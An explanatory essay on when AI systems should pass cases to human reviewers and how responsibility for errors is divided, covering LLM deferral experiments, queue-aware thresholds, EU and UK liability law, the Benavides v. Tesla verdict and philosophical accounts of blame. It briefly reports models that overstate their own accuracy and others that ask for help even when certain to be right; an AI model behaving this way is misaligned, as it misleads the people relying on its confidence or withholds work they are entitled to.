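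DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models decide when to ask for help. The models came from four families, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Meta's Llama. Each model had to make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan or whether people would find a Wikipedia comment toxic. The prompt usually included a hint about how accurate the prediction was likely to be, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person.

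The researchers then estimated each model's implicit threshold, which is the accuracy at which it asked for help half the time. GPT-5-mini's was 53%, so it acted on predictions little better than a coin toss. GPT-5-nano, from the same family, had a threshold of 91%. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the estimate was above 100%, meaning that they would have asked for help in more than half of cases even if they were certain to be right. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones.

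Nobody had told the models what an error or a review would cost, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But a company that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would have lowered its threshold by 38 points without changing any other setting.

To measure the models' confidence in their own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hints and recorded how often each model still requested help. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. A designer who checked only a model's average estimate could think it well calibrated and miss large errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates were 38 points too low on some loan cases and 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

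They also tried to correct the models' behaviour. They told two of them that a wrong answer cost four times as much as asking for help, let them reason for longer, or did both. This is how often each model made the cheaper choice:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

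Training worked better. After training on worked examples that compared the two costs, Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice almost every time, even on movie recommendations, which were not in its training. However, the prompts stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be, and the training had not taught the model to estimate this itself. Without that information, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. At the 4:1 ratio, only 48% to 68% of these choices were right.

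Newer models may know their own accuracy better, but designers would still have to test them on the kinds of case they will meet.

### When reviewers are busy

The fraud analysts in Leitão and colleagues' paper can review about 5% of purchases. That would be 50 of the 1,000 cases in the table above, but the cheapest threshold flags 80. The other 30 go unreviewed, even though reviewing them would be worth the cost. Learning to defer doesn't account for this limit, because it chooses the best decision-maker for each case separately. If one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, she gets every case, when she should get only the hardest.

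Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, make the threshold depend on the number of cases already waiting, b:

p < 1 − M(b) / E

M(b) is the total burden of flagging one more case, including the review itself and the extra waiting it causes. If the doctor is free and a flag delays nobody, M covers only the review, and with the 4:1 ratio the threshold is 75%. If a backlog doubles M, the threshold falls to 50% and the system stops flagging yes-or-no cases. It also stops flagging when the queue is full.

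The total penalty for waiting grows faster than the number of cases because each case waits for those ahead of it. Suppose the doctor finishes one case per hour and each case adds a penalty of 1 for every hour it is in the queue. The total penalty is then 55 for 10 cases and 210 for 20.

Two patients could therefore have identical X-rays and get different treatment. The system flags one X-ray on a quiet morning, and a doctor finds the patient's pneumonia. It doesn't flag the other on a busy afternoon, and that patient goes home untreated. Missing his pneumonia is an avoidable error, because a doctor would have found it too. But the hospital doesn't have enough doctors to read every image, and the designers' rule makes the best use of those it has.

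Saketos and colleagues also give a good reason to flag many cases at first. A system gets feedback on its accuracy only when a person reviews a case. If it starts by overestimating its accuracy on some type of case, it will stop flagging that type and the error will never be corrected. Their method starts by assuming that the AI is unreliable at every level of confidence, and flags less as reviews show otherwise. It also assumes that the experts are always right, so it can't detect when asking a particular doctor is pointless.

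### Designer or deployer

The attribution rule leaves out the deployer, although the designers often can't know what a review costs at a particular hospital or how many doctors will be on duty. If Carla's hospital investigates her case, it might find any of the following:

| Finding | Who is at fault |
|---|---|
| 20% of patients whose images score 0.06 have pneumonia | The designers, for an overconfident network |
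| The scores are accurate for adults, but Carla is a child and nobody tested the network on children | The designers, or the hospital if they had told it to use the system only for adults |
| The score is accurate, but the threshold is too high for the harm that a missed case does | Whoever set the threshold |
| The threshold is right for a properly staffed department, but the queue was full | The hospital, unless it had no realistic way to hire more doctors |
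| The score, the threshold and the staffing were all reasonable | Nobody |

Carla's error is avoidable in every row. To tell the rows apart, the hospital needs to know how accurate scores like hers usually are, who chose the threshold and how long the queue was.

Some failures involve both the designers and the deployer. Leitão and colleagues point out that when designers train the AI and the flagging rule together, the AI can specialise in the cases it keeps and become useless on the ones it flags. If the deployer later cuts its review team, the AI will have to decide cases it never learned to handle. The deployer made the cut, but the designers built a system that couldn't cope with one and should at least have warned the deployer.

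A system can also get worse over time. Fraudsters change their methods in response to detection, so a network that was well calibrated when the designers delivered it may be overconfident a year later. Its records are a poor basis for retraining because people have reviewed only the cases it flagged.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The law sometimes holds the maker of a product liable even if the maker was not careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, does so for products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. It covers software, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's recitals treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

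A manufacturer must compensate people harmed by its *defective* products. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. An avoidable error doesn't prove that a system was defective, since people may not be entitled to expect a system that never errs. Releasing a better version doesn't show that the old one was defective either. Designers who chose a sensible threshold and tested it properly therefore have a fair chance of defending it.

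The patient normally has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that kind of defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it, so Carla might not need to prove that a doctor would have spotted her pneumonia. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, and in Ben's case it could point to the dozen doctors who missed the shadow. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it once the patient has shown that it is likely.

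A manufacturer's liability to the patient isn't reduced when someone else contributed to the harm. If a defective network misleads a careless doctor, the patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the doctor or hospital under national law. The attribution rule would never divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the doctor in this way. A contract can't limit the manufacturer's liability to the patient. The usual instruction that makes the health professional responsible for every decision, which Nash and colleagues described, would probably not protect the manufacturer.

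A hospital also becomes a manufacturer if it develops a system for its own use or substantially modifies one it bought. Changing a threshold could count as a substantial modification if it makes the system more dangerous in a way that the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment. The change probably wouldn't count if the manufacturer made the threshold adjustable and assessed the whole range.

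Manufacturers can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. But if the problem was a missing safety update that they could have supplied, they generally can't escape liability by arguing that the product was safe when they sold it. This second rule could apply to a network that has become overconfident since its release.

The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it wouldn't help someone whom an AI had wrongly refused a loan. It also leaves ordinary negligence claims against doctors and hospitals to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility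 among the many companies involved in an AI system. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were split in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

### Transition demands in self-driving cars

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides responsibility at the request for help, much as Qi, Schölkopf and Jin do. The request, which the Act calls a *transition demand*, is a self-driving car's instruction to the person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", to take control by the end of a set period.

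Before that period ends, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives. Afterwards, they generally lose this immunity and are liable like any other driver, according to the part of the Act called *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024). But a demand ends the immunity only if the car issued it in accordance with the legal requirements. As far as reasonably practicable, those must ensure that:

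- any legal user can perceive the demand, including users with disabilities
- the user has enough time to prepare and take over
- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime
- the car gives another alert when the time is up
- the car deals safely with a user who doesn't respond

Beckers and colleagues describe a driver, Bob, who needs 10 seconds to take over a car that will crash in 8. Under the Act, the manufacturer couldn't make Bob criminally responsible by having the car sound an alarm at the last moment. Bob would keep his immunity even if he had plenty of time and failed to respond, if the car then did something dangerous because it couldn't cope safely without him.

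The attribution rule doesn't require the reviewer to have enough time and information to decide the case, so it applies even to a reviewer who has 29 seconds to read an X-ray. If the rule did require this, responsibility would pass to the doctor only when she had both. Designers would then gain nothing by flagging more X-rays than she could properly review.

The Act also covers problems that the car caused before the user took over. Suppose the car speeds into a bend and the user takes over too late to avoid a collision. The user isn't guilty of an offence that results from what the car did, provided that they then drove as well as could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver. Under the attribution rule, it would matter whether the user would have crashed if they had been driving from the start.

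These rules weren't yet in full effect in late 2026. The Department for Transport expects the whole Act to apply from the second half of 2027, and in *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework* it asked for views on how transition demands should work. The government has also consulted on safety principles, which aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers (CMS, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). This is a more demanding baseline than whoever happens to be in the driving seat.

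### Benavides v. Tesla

In the United States, a jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer by percentage. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour with Autopilot engaged. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee had already settled with Angulo and Benavides' family when their case against Tesla went to trial. Their lawyer accepted that McGee had been negligent but argued that Tesla had let drivers behave recklessly by not making Autopilot switch off as soon as they showed signs of distraction, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case*. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault and that the car had no defect.

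In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Of the compensatory damages Tesla has to pay, $19.5 million is for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million is for Angulo, according to CBT News. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla's total bill depends much more on how badly the jury thought it had behaved than on its 33% share of responsibility.

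The attribution rule would have assigned all the responsibility to one side. If McGee would have stopped in an ordinary car, the crash was avoidable, and the AI and its designers would be responsible. If he would have driven through the intersection anyway, the crash was inevitable, and responsibility would depend on whether Autopilot had flagged the case. Autopilot only assists the driver, so one could say that it flags every case, which would make McGee fully responsible. But if a case counts as flagged only when the car requests help at that moment, Tesla would be fully responsible.

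In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and stressed that the jury had put most of the fault on the driver.

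The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber wants the court to throw out the whole verdict, partly because it thinks the law shouldn't require carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. If the court agrees, designers could defend a system by showing that it was no less safe than competing systems, even if they could have made it safer cheaply.

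## How large each share is, and whether an AI can hold one

The jury in the Tesla case put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on the company. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's rule can't produce such percentages. It makes "both" the AI and the designers of the flagging rule responsible for every error in an unflagged case. Researchers have proposed calculating each party's share either by giving each party its own score or by dividing a fixed total among the parties.

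### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give each cause of an outcome a degree of responsibility of

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five voters had chosen the opponent instead, the count would have been 6–5, and any of the six remaining supporters could have reversed it by switching. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate had won 5–4, each of the five winning voters would have a degree of 1, so the degrees don't have to add up to 1.

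The doctor would have found Carla's pneumonia if the network's score had been 0.3 instead of 0.06, or if the designers had set the lower threshold at 0.05 instead of 0.2. Either change alone would have been enough, so the AI and the designers each have a k of 0 and a degree of responsibility of 1. This resembles the product liability rule that lets a patient claim full compensation from a manufacturer even if somebody else contributed to the harm.

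The X-ray of a sixth patient, Felix, also scored 0.06 and went unflagged. His doctor reads too fast and would have missed the shadow, but she would have seen it on a second look. The error is inevitable by Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's definition. A flag would have prevented it only if the doctor had also taken more care, so k is 1, and the AI and the designers each have a degree of 1/2. The doctor's degree is also 1/2, because her care would have mattered only if someone had sent her the image.

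A dozen doctors missed the shadow in Ben's case. If we may still imagine a doctor finding it, the failure to flag gets 1/2, as in Felix's case. Chockler and Halpern mention a stricter definition of causation that rules out unreasonable possibilities, which would give the failure to flag 0.

They also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected beforehand. For example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and none of them knows who has the only rifle with live bullets. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If, as before, doctors find the pneumonia in eight out of ten images like Ben's, the designers' degree of blame for leaving a sick patient's image unflagged is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 in both Ben's case and Carla's.

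According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gerstenberg and Lagnado found that Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility predicts well how people assign responsibility within groups. But Chockler and Halpern don't offer it as a measure of moral responsibility, since it ignores what people intended.

### Shapley values

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, begin with groups. They ask how much less likely a group could have made the bad outcome by coordinating, and discount the answer for what that would have cost. They then divide the blameworthiness of the whole group among its members, subject to three requirements:

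- The shares add up to the total.
- Renaming the parties changes nothing.
- If a party adds at least as much to every group's blameworthiness in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large there.

Only the Shapley value meets all three. For a party j, it is

share of j = sum over groups S that include j of w(S) × (v(S) − v(S without j))

w(S) = (s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n!

Here v(S) is the blameworthiness of group S, s is the number of parties in S, and n is the total number of parties. An easier way to get the same result is to have the parties join one at a time, note how much blameworthiness each one adds, and average that amount over every possible order.

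If we ignore costs for simplicity, v is 1 for a group that could have prevented the error and 0 for any other. The AI and the designers could each have prevented Carla's error on their own, so whichever joins first adds 1, the other adds 0, and each gets a share of 1/2. The doctor adds nothing in any order, because she would have read the image correctly anyway.

For Felix, a group needs the reviewer and at least one party that could have got the image to her:

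| Order of joining | Who makes prevention possible |
|---|---|
| AI, designers, reviewer | Reviewer |
| AI, reviewer, designers | Reviewer |
| Designers, AI, reviewer | Reviewer |
| Designers, reviewer, AI | Reviewer |
| Reviewer, AI, designers | AI |
| Reviewer, designers, AI | Designers |

The reviewer gets 4/6, or 2/3, and the AI and the designers get 1/6 each. In Ben's case, no amount of reviewer effort would have helped, so no group could have prevented the error and nobody gets a share.

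These results assume that the AI could only have flagged the image, not diagnosed it correctly. This is questionable, because a score of 0.3 would have produced a flag and a score of 0.9 the right diagnosis, and it is hard to see why the network could have given only the first score. If it could have given either, the AI could have prevented any of these errors on its own. It would then bear 2/3 of the responsibility in Felix's case, with 1/6 each for the designers and the reviewer, and all of the responsibility in Ben's case.

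Blame also depends on how much it would have cost to act differently. In one of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, five members of a seven-person committee vote against a bill that everyone wants to pass. Two of them hold the same beliefs about their colleagues, but changing her vote would have cost one of them 2,000 and the other 500. The first member's degree of blameworthiness is 0.073 and the second's is 0.120. By the same logic, designers who could have moved a threshold without overloading the reviewers should get more blame than designers who couldn't.

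### The objections to Shapley values

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin reject Shapley values because they think the method puts more blame on whoever contributes more to a task and relies on real-world probabilities instead of the standards a responsible AI should meet.

The first objection rests on a misreading of "contribution". In Friedenberg and Halpern's method, a party's contribution is what it adds to the group's power to prevent the bad outcome. A doctor who reads 900 images perfectly has done much of the work, but her share of responsibility in Carla's case is still zero. The paper that Qi, Schölkopf and Jin cite in support is about a different use of Shapley values, measuring how important each input is to a model's predictions.

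Felix's case suggests a better objection, since his doctor gets two thirds of the responsibility for an image that nobody showed her. Her share is large because preventing the error required her and either the AI or the designers. A hospital can use that share to see how much depended on her, but it is a poor measure of blame. Leaving her out because she had no chance to act doesn't justify Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's verdict either. The AI and the designers couldn't have prevented the error without her, so their shares would fall to zero.

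More capable parties also tend to get larger shares. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) describe two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. If both had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The cars crash only if both fail to stop, so they would still have crashed with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and Mu and Najib divide only the remaining 0.88. The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24. The first car's larger share seems reasonable here because it was more likely to have prevented the crash by braking.

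The second objection fails because Friedenberg and Halpern let the user choose the probabilities. They can be one party's own beliefs, or what society thinks a reasonable party should have believed. Choosing the second also fixes most of the problem with Felix. Take the earlier figures for images like his, a 10% chance of error if the system leaves them unflagged and 4% if it flags them. Suppose a more careful reviewer would cut this to 2%, and ignore costs again:

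- The AI adds 0.06 when it joins first (two orders), 0.08 when it joins straight after the reviewer (one order) and nothing otherwise. Its share is 0.20 / 6 = 0.033.
- The designers are in the same position, so they also get 0.033.
- The reviewer adds 0.02 in four of the six orders, which gives 0.013.

The AI and the designers now have about 42% each, and the reviewer has 17%. No one is responsible for the remaining 2% chance of error, because no one could have removed it. The shares are the same for Ben, Carla and Felix because the network treated their images as similar. The method that Qi, Schölkopf and Jin rejected gives a result close to what they wanted.

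Some philosophers doubt that blame can always be divided into shares. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a good stew, in which no ingredient is responsible for a particular fraction of the taste.

The shares also depend on which parties are counted, which is a practical difficulty. If the hospital could also have lowered the threshold, responsibility for Carla's error is split three ways. For Felix, adding the hospital raises the reviewer's share from 2/3 to 3/4, though she has done nothing different. Removing the AI makes the designers wholly responsible for Carla, and splits responsibility for Felix equally between them and the reviewer. Giving the AI's share to the designers instead would leave them with only 1/3 for Felix. Anyone calculating the shares therefore has to decide first whether the AI is a party.

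### If nobody can hold the AI's share

Carro and Lagnado found that people blame AI systems, but this doesn't show that an AI can deserve blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that some of the responsibility for what learning machines do belongs to nobody. To be responsible, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets these conditions. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, so whoever uses the machine as directed is responsible for the results. If a candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

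This arrangement fails for a machine that learns. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't steer it there, and the programmer wrote a sound learning method, but the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars.

Another of Matthias's examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells. He notes that a human expert could check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but then nobody would need the machine. Flagging is a compromise, because the expert checks and takes responsibility for only some of the cases. If Matthias is right, there may be nobody responsible for errors in the rest.

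Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar conclusion about future weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines one that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, and considers three candidates for responsibility:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. Once it learns and decides for itself, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
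- The commanding officer is responsible for a shell that lands in the wrong place, but didn't choose this target.
- The machine can't be responsible unless people could punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to be responsible themselves. He concludes that using the weapons would be unethical. Keeping a person in charge of the final decision wouldn't fully solve the problem. A pilot who fires because a computer has labelled an aircraft hostile is relying on a judgement that somebody else, or nobody, is responsible for. Elena's doctor, who changed a correct diagnosis after seeing the network's answer, was in a similar position.

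On this view, Carla can hold the designers responsible for their half, but nobody is responsible for the AI's half. The argument is weaker for an X-ray network than for the machines that Matthias and Sparrow had in mind. If the network stops learning before its release, the designers can test the version that hospitals will use. They can measure how often it misses pneumonia in images that score 0.06, although they can't predict that it will miss Carla's. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is "autonomous" only in that it is somewhat unpredictable, the officer who uses it takes on the risk, as with artillery. By that reasoning, the hospital would be responsible for the AI's half.

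### If there is no gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that machines create a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises the argument as a dilemma. If we can trace a machine's action back to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame, then nobody is responsible and it was a mistake to demand that someone be blamed. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* names Königs as another philosopher who disputes the gap.

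The most persuasive version of this view is based on the duties people already have. If the designers or the hospital neglected their duties, Carla can blame them. If they all did their jobs, her case is sad but no more puzzling than a good doctor's honest mistake, and she may still be entitled to compensation.

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, describe a radiologist who suspected that a tumour was malignant. An AI with a better record than his own classified it as benign with high confidence, so he deferred to it, and the patient died. Lang and colleagues argue that excusing him because he met the standard of care, or because an AI with a 2.5% error rate is within an acceptable limit, assumes the point in dispute, which is whether meeting the standard is morally enough. They also find it odd to hold him fully responsible because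 he chose to rely on the AI, since sharing a task normally means sharing the blame.

This is a good reply to anyone who holds the radiologist solely responsible. It is less effective against the view that sometimes nobody is to blame, because a bad outcome doesn't prove that there is blame left to assign. If Tigard is right, then Qi, Schölkopf and Jin should delete "AI" from their rule and hold the designers responsible only where they neglected a duty, rather than for every avoidable error.

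### If an AI can be responsible as a company can

Companies don't suffer in Sparrow's sense, but courts convict them and people blame them. The philosopher Christian List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that some organised groups are responsible for what they do, over and above the responsibility of their members. This matters when a group does harm that the faults of its individual members are too small to account for.

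List (2021) suggests that if an organisation can be responsible without having a mind like a person's, perhaps a sufficiently sophisticated AI can too. He treats consciousness as a separate matter. A conscious AI might deserve a stronger moral status, but he considers that possibility very hypothetical.

The comparison has some promise because it doesn't depend on whether a machine has feelings. But a company can consider a complaint, admit that it broke a rule, change how it works and pay damages, whereas the X-ray network only turns an image into a number. It can't consider whether it should have asked for help, so it can't hold the half of the responsibility that the Shapley calculation assigns to it. A language model can at least discuss its mistakes and give reasons for its choices, but it has no money to compensate anyone.

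According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, List would have regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers designed it to be moral or someone had agreed to take over its liability. This practical proposal doesn't rely on every AI being responsible. The paper objects that requiring moral design is too demanding for current technology, and that regulators have other ways to check an AI's quality.

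### If people accept the AI's share in advance

Lang and colleagues also want people to take over the AI's responsibility, but they mean moral responsibility and set legal liability aside. Drawing on Maximilian Kiener, they argue that someone can become responsible by saying so, as when a person ends a dispute with "it was my fault" without being sure that it was. They divide the work as follows:

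| Responsibility | Who should accept it |
|---|---|
| Explaining the AI's recommendation to the patient | Hospital and its staff |
| Answering for harm that has already happened | Hospital and its staff |
| Anticipating where the AI will go wrong | Developers and their companies |
| Preventing the same error from happening again | Developers and their companies |

Their reason is that all of these people chose to make or use the system knowing that it would sometimes err and that nobody could fully explain why. They argue that refusing to accept responsibility would be wrong but wouldn't make anyone blameworthy. Accepting responsibility could expose a doctor to a lawsuit, but they answer that doctors should face fewer claims overall if the AI really reduces errors.

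This proposal would give Carla more than a numerical division of responsibility does. The hospital would owe her an explanation and some form of redress, and the developers would have to find out why the network gave her image such a low score. But accepting a job doesn't make someone deserve resentment, so the proposal replaces the AI's moral blame with role responsibility. It also depends on people volunteering. If a company can refuse without being blameworthy, a hospital would be wise to settle these duties in a contract before it switches the system on.

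### Agents that decide when to ask

All of these calculations assume that the AI and the flagging rule are separate and that different people can change each. The X-ray system fits this assumption, because its designers can move the thresholds without changing the network. Agents built on language models fit it less clearly, because they work through a task in many steps and can stop at any step to ask for help.

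Some designs keep the two apart. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studied a small model that can hand a task to a stronger one partway through its answer. At each step, the system estimates the probability b that the small model will finish correctly. In the simplest version of the rule, it hands over if

b < q − γ/L + m × κ/L

where q is the probability that the helper gets it right, γ is the cost of asking, L is the cost of a wrong answer, m is the number of steps left and κ is the cost of each step. Suppose the helper is right 90% of the time and a wrong answer costs four times as much as asking. At the last step the threshold is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, the same as the flagging threshold in the previous section for a reviewer who errs 10% of the time. With 100 steps to go, each costing a thousandth of L, it is 0.75, because finishing alone would also be expensive. The best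 policy sometimes waits instead, since the next few steps may show whether the model is on the right track.

Shaikh used coding tasks to test a version with a fixed threshold, in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand over to one with 7 billion. With the same amount of compute, it did better than waiting until the small model had finished to decide whether to hand over. The main danger is a model that is "confidently wrong", as the X-ray network was about Carla. But an investigator could tell whether the estimate or the threshold was at fault, because Shaikh's system computes them separately.

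In a simpler agent, a single model both does the work and writes the request for help. Nobody has set a threshold, and as the previous section described, models from the same family ask for help at very different levels of accuracy. The equations in the first section treated G (whether the system flags the case) and M (the AI's answer) as separate variables, so we could change G without changing M. An investigator could rerun this agent with an added instruction to ask for help, but the instruction might also change how it does the rest of the task.

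Dividing responsibility between the AI and the designers then means little, because the training that shapes the agent's answers also shapes when it asks. For an error like Carla's, the model's developer would be the only party left and have the whole share. But a company that uses the agent can usually add its own instructions about when to ask. If better instructions would have prevented the error, the developer and the company get 1/2 each.

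Agents that take many steps also make it harder to say which errors are inevitable. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin leave sequences of decisions to future research, and Friedenberg and Halpern's method allows each party only one action. Suppose an agent handles an insurance claim. At step 5 it wrongly tells the customer that the policy covers the damage. At step 20 it asks an employee whether to pay, and she approves the payment because the company has already promised it. If the human-only baseline starts at the beginning of the claim, she would have read the policy and refused, so the error is avoidable and the AI and the designers are responsible. But if the baseline starts at step 20, after the promise, she would have made the same decision without the AI. The error is then inevitable and flagged, and she is responsible.
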